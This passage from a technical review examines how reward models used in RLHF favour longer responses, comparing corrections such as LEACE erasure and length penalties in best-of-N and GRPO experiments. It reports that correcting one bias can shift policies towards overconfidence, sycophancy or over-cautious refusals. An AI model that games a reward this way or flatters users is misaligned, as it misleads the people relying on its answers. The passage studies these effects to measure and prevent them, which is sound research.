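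Lamparth and colleagues treat this as a correction that lowers the pooled correlation but fails when a policy is optimized against the reward model. The lower correlation is weak evidence that the correction works, because fitting a curve to pooled data and subtracting it produces such a drop almost automatically.

Huang and colleagues had obtained much better results with policy training. They used a reward model to score an existing collection of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then paired the highest-reward response to each prompt with the lowest. They trained policies on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to prefer the better response in each pair without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Compared with the original rewards, calibrated rewards raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about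 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight standard benchmarks, but calibration reduced this loss. A fixed penalty per character had similar benefits.

These pairs also compare responses to the same prompt, so the choice of reward models probably explains much of the contrast. Both reward models in the DPO experiments were among eight that Huang and colleagues had identified as strongly biased towards length. In another test, they told the same language model to answer briefly or in detail. For all eight reward models, its win rate varied less with these instructions under calibrated rewards than under a fixed length penalty. A pooled correction can therefore work when a reward model strongly prefers longer responses to the same prompt. In the newer models, which had only a slight preference, the same method mostly corrected for differences between prompts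 and overcorrected.

### Fitting an eraser for best-of-N

Best-of-N only ever compares responses to the same prompt, so an eraser meant for it should be fitted to differences within prompts:

1. Sample many responses to each of several hundred prompts from the policy that the reward model will be used with.
2. Subtract each prompt's average activation from the activations of its responses, and its average length from their lengths.
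3. Compute the covariance c between activation and length, and the covariance matrix Σ, from these deviations.
4. Use c and Σ to calculate the new reward head, and test it on prompts that played no part in the fit.

Applied to the example with prompts A and B, this procedure finds no relation between reward and length and leaves the rewards unchanged.

Another advantage of using the deviations for Σ as well as for c is that LEACE then makes the smallest possible change to the within-prompt differences that best-of-N uses. If Σ also included differences between prompts, LEACE would balance this against preserving shifts that have no effect on selection.

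Fein and colleagues compare the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, which already cancels the differences between prompts but uses only 1,172 of the 18,752 responses they sampled. Using all of them would provide more than four times as many independent within-prompt deviations as the roughly 4,000 coordinates of the larger models' activations, largely removing the shortage of data that makes LEACE risky with 500 contrast pairs. On the fitting prompts, LEACE would make the average within-prompt covariance exactly zero. No one has tested whether it would also remove more of the correlation that the projection left in the Skywork models on new prompts.

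One fixed direction may not correct a reward that favours longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others, so a developer should check how much the correlation between reward and length varies across prompts, as well as its mean. Prompts whose response lengths vary widely also dominate the average covariance unless the developer first divides each prompt's lengths by their standard deviation.

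The longer of two answers to the same question may be the better one, so fitting within prompts doesn't show whether length is a confounder. If the developer knows which responses are correct, they can subtract separate averages for the correct and incorrect responses to each question. The covariance then describes how activations vary with length when correctness is the same, which is closer to the bias that Fein and colleagues set out to remove.

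### Best-of-N with an edited reward head

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer with larger values of N and with reinforcement learning. They used RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model and Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B as the policies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether it was unnecessarily verbose. The researchers instructed it to ignore length, formatting and confident tone when rating quality.

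For best-of-N, the original and edited heads scored the same candidates, so any difference in the selected responses comes from the edit. The table compares results from the original head and BiasReducer-M, which combines up to four edits.

| Policy | N | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
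| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

The edited head selected responses that were 10% to 17% shorter and less often verbose, with about the same quality. Quality ratings rose in all six comparisons, but four of the gains were below 0.1 on a ten-point scale. BiasReducer-S, which applies a single edit, achieved most of the reduction in verbosity. With Llama 3.2 3B and 64 candidates, for example, it lowered the share of verbose responses from 72% to 62%.

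The benefit did not disappear as N grew, which is encouraging because unequal tails in the reward distribution could have made the bias return. Between 16 and 256 candidates, the share of verbose responses under the edited head rose by four points for Qwen3-4B and five for Llama 3.2 3B. This may be a slight return of the bias, but changes this small could be noise.

RM-Mistral-7B is a favourable case for the method. Of the five reward models in the study, it had gained the most from BiasReducer-M on two of the three benchmarks. Its original head also strongly favoured longer responses, and a reward model with a weaker bias would leave less room for improvement.

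### Reinforcement learning with an edited reward head

Liu and colleagues trained two policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. They used the original head for one policy and BiasReducer-M for the other, and kept the starting point, prompts, KL penalty and schedule the same. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged each policy's responses to 100 new prompts.

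| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | BiasReducer-M | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
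| Llama 3.2 3B | BiasReducer-M | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original reward made Qwen3-4B's responses 57 words longer on average, while training on the edited reward added only 11. With the edited reward, Llama 3.2 3B's responses became shorter and less verbose than before training, so for this policy the edited reward acted more like a mild length penalty than a neutral reward. BiasReducer's stronger edits can also penalize length.

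A smaller spread of rewards probably does not explain these results. In its usual form, GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which cancels a uniform change of scale. There is also no sign in the quality ratings that the policies learned less from the edited reward.

With 100 responses per policy, the reductions in verbosity of 16 and 15 points are a little more than twice their standard error, assuming the two sets of responses are independent. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. The difference is eight responses for Llama 3.2 3B and four for Qwen3-4B, and the latter could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits also reduce sycophancy in best-of-N, but they report sycophancy only for GRPO. Qwen3-4B's gain in quality of 0.24 over the original reward is also hard to interpret, because Llama 3.2 3B showed no gain.

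These margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts. Reinforcement learning results can also vary with the random seed, and each result here comes from a single run. By contrast, Lamparth and colleagues used four seeds for each setting when they trained a policy with a length penalty.

The four GRPO runs, two of them with an edited head, seem to be the only published reinforcement learning experiments with a reward head edited in this way. Their training was light, as the original reward raised quality by only 0.05 and 0.17 points. Best-of-N also limits how far the policy can move. If no two candidates have the same reward, the KL divergence from the original policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for 64 candidates and 4.5 for 256. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and the theory predicts that the biases left after erasure will matter most under strong optimization.

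The policies in all these experiments have between one and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. A more capable policy could produce high-scoring responses that a small one rarely does. The measures of quality depend on a language model's judgment, except for the mathematics test and the standard benchmarks in the DPO experiments. If that language model shares a bias with the reward model, its ratings could hide a problem or make it look like an improvement. Human ratings of even a few hundred responses would help rule this out.

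Claude Sonnet 5 also checked each response for unsupported confidence, but Liu and colleagues did not publish those results. They would be especially useful because a policy that can no longer increase its reward with longer answers may learn to increase it by sounding more certain.

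## Whether the bias is gone or has moved to another feature

A reward model usually has several biases, and correcting one leaves the others in place. If the biases are correlated, the correction can also change how far the policy moves along the remaining ones. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when the policy shifts along another spurious feature and true quality does not improve.

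### Length and confidence in a small example

Suppose a response's activation has two coordinates, one for the response's length and one for how confident it sounds. Under the reference policy, both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5, perhaps because hedging adds words. The reward is the sum of the two coordinates, and β is 1.

Under the rule for normal activations, the average of each feature moves by the covariance of that feature with the reward, divided by β. This covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for both length and confidence, so both averages rise by 0.5. The table compares these increases with the results of three corrections for length. The orthogonal projection removes the direction (1, −0.5), which is the covariance of the activations with length.

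| Reward | Weights on length and confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length term deleted | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | 0.9 |
| LEACE | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.75 |

Deleting the length term makes responses shorter than the reference policy's, because the remaining reward for confidence favours short answers. Both erasure methods keep just enough weight on length to cancel this indirect effect, so the average length stays the same as the reference policy's. But all three methods raise confidence more than the original reward did, because the original also rewarded length, and longer answers tend to sound less confident.

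A change in the reward's scale doesn't explain the extra confidence. The two erased heads are multiples of each other, and if a developer rescales either one to the original variance, confidence rises by 0.87.

Erasing length would help if the correlation were instead positive, so that confident answers tended to be longer. At a correlation of 0.5, the original reward would raise average length and average confidence by 1.5 each. With LEACE, average length would stay at 0 and average confidence would rise by only 0.75.

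### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policy for the original reward with the optimal policy for the corrected reward at the same β. They check how average true quality changes and whether the average of any untargeted spurious feature changes.

| Average true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
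|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

A correction that reduces one bias but worsens another is easy to mistake for a success, because the gain from reducing the first bias outweighs any damage from the second. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried real information about quality.

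The right-hand column counts a change in either direction, so some of the labels are misleading. In the example with the positive correlation, erasing length also reduces the shift towards confidence. Most developers would welcome this, but the scheme counts it as a change in another spurious feature. The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose the original reward depended only on length. With the negative correlation, its optimal policy would sound less confident than the reference policy. Erasing length would restore the reference policy's level of confidence, but this would also count as a change. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change and the reference policy's average for each feature.

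The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer uses to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that includes both length and its square, so its slope differs between short and long responses. When they fitted the correction on responses of average length, it removed a bonus for length and led to harmful substitution. When they fitted it on responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the slope was negative, so the correction added a bonus for length and led to contaminated success. The original reward and reference policy were the same in both cases.

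### Why scores on fixed responses cannot separate the outcomes

The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers fit or check a correction. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on it can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates between fixed responses, correlations between reward and length, and any combination of these. It applies to RewardBench 2's accuracy and to RM-Bench.

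The proof uses four cases with the same reward model and audit responses but different reference policies. Each response has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. True reward is quality alone, while the reward model adds up all three. The features are independent among the audit responses, so a correction fitted to those responses deletes the length term and leaves confidence plus quality. The proof also applies to LEACE and the orthogonal projection, because they would make the same correction on these responses.

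Every audit score is identical in the four cases because the audit responses and their rewards are the same, but the correlations between features differ across the reference policies. With β = 1, deleting the length term changes the average of every other feature by minus that feature's correlation with length under the reference policy.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
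|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The value 0.1 stands for any small positive number. Confidence falls in the substitution case, which makes it an odd example of a bias moving to another feature. Changing that correlation to −0.5 would make confidence rise without affecting the rest of the argument, so the theorem doesn't depend on the loose definition.

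The general framework assumes that rewards and features are bounded under the reference policy. Normally distributed variables are unbounded, so the proof truncates them at a distant limit and shows that the outcomes stay the same. The framework also assumes that no feature is redundant and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. This last condition is doubtful for features that are counts, since a five-word answer can't contain twenty bullet points. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the distinction between spurious and relevant features as approximate in such cases.

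The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often audit scores are misleading in practice. It also applies only when the audit distribution differs from the reference policy. This is normal for a public benchmark, but a developer can avoid it by using responses from the policy they are about to train. If β is known, the developer can estimate the optimal policy's averages without any training by weighting each of these responses by exp(r/β) and normalizing the weights for each prompt. Doing this with both the original and the corrected reward gives an estimate of every change in the table, if the developer can measure true quality.

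The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimization because a few responses receive nearly all the weight. For normally distributed rewards, the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by exp(−Var(r)/β²). With a variance of 1, this factor is 37% at β = 1 and about 1 in 8,000 at β = 1/3.

An even simpler warning sign is the covariance between each feature and the corrected reward across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. In the two-feature example, confidence has a covariance of 0.5 with the original reward and 0.75 with the reward after LEACE, so the problem can be detected before training. If activations aren't normally distributed, this covariance predicts only how the features' averages begin to change when β is large.

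### What measurements on the optimized policies add

A second theorem shows that the developer can distinguish the outcomes by also sampling from the two optimized policies. The definitions refer only to changes in average quality and average features between these policies, so measuring those averages determines the class. The argument does not depend on how the policies were produced, and Lamparth and colleagues extend it to policies trained with direct preference optimization.

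The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true quality of the responses and has a complete list of the spurious features. Neither assumption is realistic for open-ended writing. The theorem therefore specifies what to measure, but not how to measure true quality or find every spurious feature.

Real samples also never show a change of exactly zero, so by default Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds its margin of error at a stated significance level. A small study has wide margins, so it is more likely to report that no other feature changed. In the example, LEACE raises confidence by 0.25 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size four times out of five takes about 250 independent responses from each policy. Measuring many features makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 40%.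 Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using as the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues had corrected. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting. Training ran for 600 steps on general instructions, with responses limited to 256 tokens.

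They then tested the policies on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct, and used MMLU to check general ability. The AUC in the table measures how well a policy's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
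| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At λ = 8, the policies were also significantly less accurate on TriviaQA, expressed more confidence, and were worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Training without the penalty produced none of these problems, so the penalty caused them. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality.

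Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and only 0.04 of that increase comes from higher stated confidence. The experiment doesn't establish why accuracy fell. The policy may have learned to drop hedges, which use extra tokens and which this reward model scores lower anyway, and become less careful in the process. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether reward still rose with confidence among the trained policies' responses, or whether the policies refused to answer more often. A numerical confidence rating on a trivia answer also differs from a confident tone in the open-ended responses that the reward model scored.

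The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for one policy is about three percentage points either way, so the four policies must have differed considerably.

This experiment used a length penalty, not a projection. The two-feature example suggests that the mechanism carries over, since deleting the length term and erasing length both increase confidence when the two features are negatively correlated. The size of the effect may not carry over, because an ideal erasure would keep the average length near the original 192 tokens, while λ = 8 reduced it to 170. The setting closest to erasure is λ = 4, which averaged 188 tokens. At that setting, accuracy fell by four points and confidence rose by two, and both changes were at or near the limit of statistical significance.

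Unlike a correction based on token count, a projection can also remove other features that overlap with length in the activations. If the length direction includes some of the signal for hedging, the projection also changes the reward for hedging, which could reduce the problem or make it worse. The GRPO runs with BiasReducer's edited heads are closer to erasure, but without published figures for confidence, they aren't enough to settle the question.

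Erasing length and hedging together is an obvious remedy for this substitution. If activations are normally distributed, it would keep the averages of both features unchanged. Fein and colleagues combined these two corrections with two others, but reported the result only on fixed benchmark responses. The remaining reward would still act on every feature that was not erased.

It is hard to predict which feature the optimization pressure will move to. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues, who trained three other policies with the same kind of length penalty and found that the responses drifted into over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. However, the evidence is a set of examples, with no measured comparison to an unpenalized policy.

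Sycophancy is similarly unpredictable, because its relation to length varies. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. In that setting, a reward that favours shorter answers would also favour endorsement. But in the exploit research they cite, length bias and sycophancy rose together. Their own GRPO runs showed no significant change in how often the policy abandoned its answers when a user objected.

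### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with the evidence needed to certify success. They sorted the works into three groups:

- In five works, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the survey authors' own best-of-64 tests.
- Twelve works report that the optimized policy improved but don't measure enough of the other features that might have changed.
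- Thirteen works either don't measure the quality of an optimized policy or don't isolate the effect of the correction on it.

The projection of Fein and colleagues is in the first group because it made one of the five reward models select worse responses. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both that paper and the survey, so the survey's criticism also applies to their own method. The other four results could be successes or contaminated successes, because length was the only feature the tests tracked.

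*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) is typical of the second group. It fits a nonlinear curve to the relation between length and reward and uses the curve to separate the two. According to the survey, the length-controlled win rate rose and responses became shorter in all seven reported settings, which included best-of-N and several training methods. The results are consistent with success, but would look the same if the policies had also become overconfident in a way that the judge favored or did not detect.

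Correcting several biases at once doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* targets length, sycophancy and format biases, and reports better results after RLHF. The survey still places it in the third group because the paper's evidence doesn't show whether the method removed bias or just improved performance on later tasks in general.

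The survey's most useful finding is that no surveyed work measured the optimized policy's confidence, although confidence is one of the features a length correction is most likely to affect. The headline result is less surprising, because Lamparth and colleagues judged earlier work by a standard they had just introduced. A missing measurement also doesn't imply that a method failed. BiasReducer, which the survey doesn't include, comes fairly close to meeting the standard and mainly lacks results for confidence.

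### Reporting rules and their limits

Lamparth and colleagues propose four rules for anyone who claims to have corrected a reward model:

1. Use the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, and report the changes in true quality and in the features.
2. Measure features that the correction doesn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction.
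4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and fit the correction on differences between responses to the same prompt.

The fourth rule follows from the proof, where the reference policy alone determines the outcome. The rules take little work to apply to best-of-N, because the developer can score one set of candidates with both reward models and compare the responses they select. Fein and colleagues would only need to measure confidence and sycophancy in those responses. Reinforcement learning takes more work, because the variation between the GRPO runs suggests that one run per setting is not enough.

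Passing the test would rule out substitution only among the measured features. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and recommend wording such as "no substitution within the measured panel". A black-box audit they cite indicates how many features the panel might need. It examined 17 candidate features in the reward model from the GRPO experiment and found 10 that the model rewarded and a stronger language model disliked. These included triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to check, and invented quotations from officials.

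The classification can also depend on which measure stands in for true quality. The penalty at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution on TriviaQA, but the same policies would count as neutral substitution on MMLU, where accuracy didn't change significantly. Neither benchmark measures the style and helpfulness that RLHF is supposed to improve. To measure those, a developer needs human raters or a language model judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases.

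A policy's average confidence would stay the same if it became more confident when it was wrong and equally less confident when it was right. The AUC would reveal this problem, as it helped to do in the GRPO experiment, but the formal classification doesn't use the AUC.

When quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of these improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they conclude that the correction removed useful information about quality. The test is practical for a projection, which already has an adjustable strength α, but the second conclusion isn't always right. In the overcorrection case from the proof, quality falls in proportion to the strength, so every partial correction lowers quality even though length has no effect on true quality. This happens only because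 the reference policy's longer answers happen to be better, and the reward for length had been selecting them.
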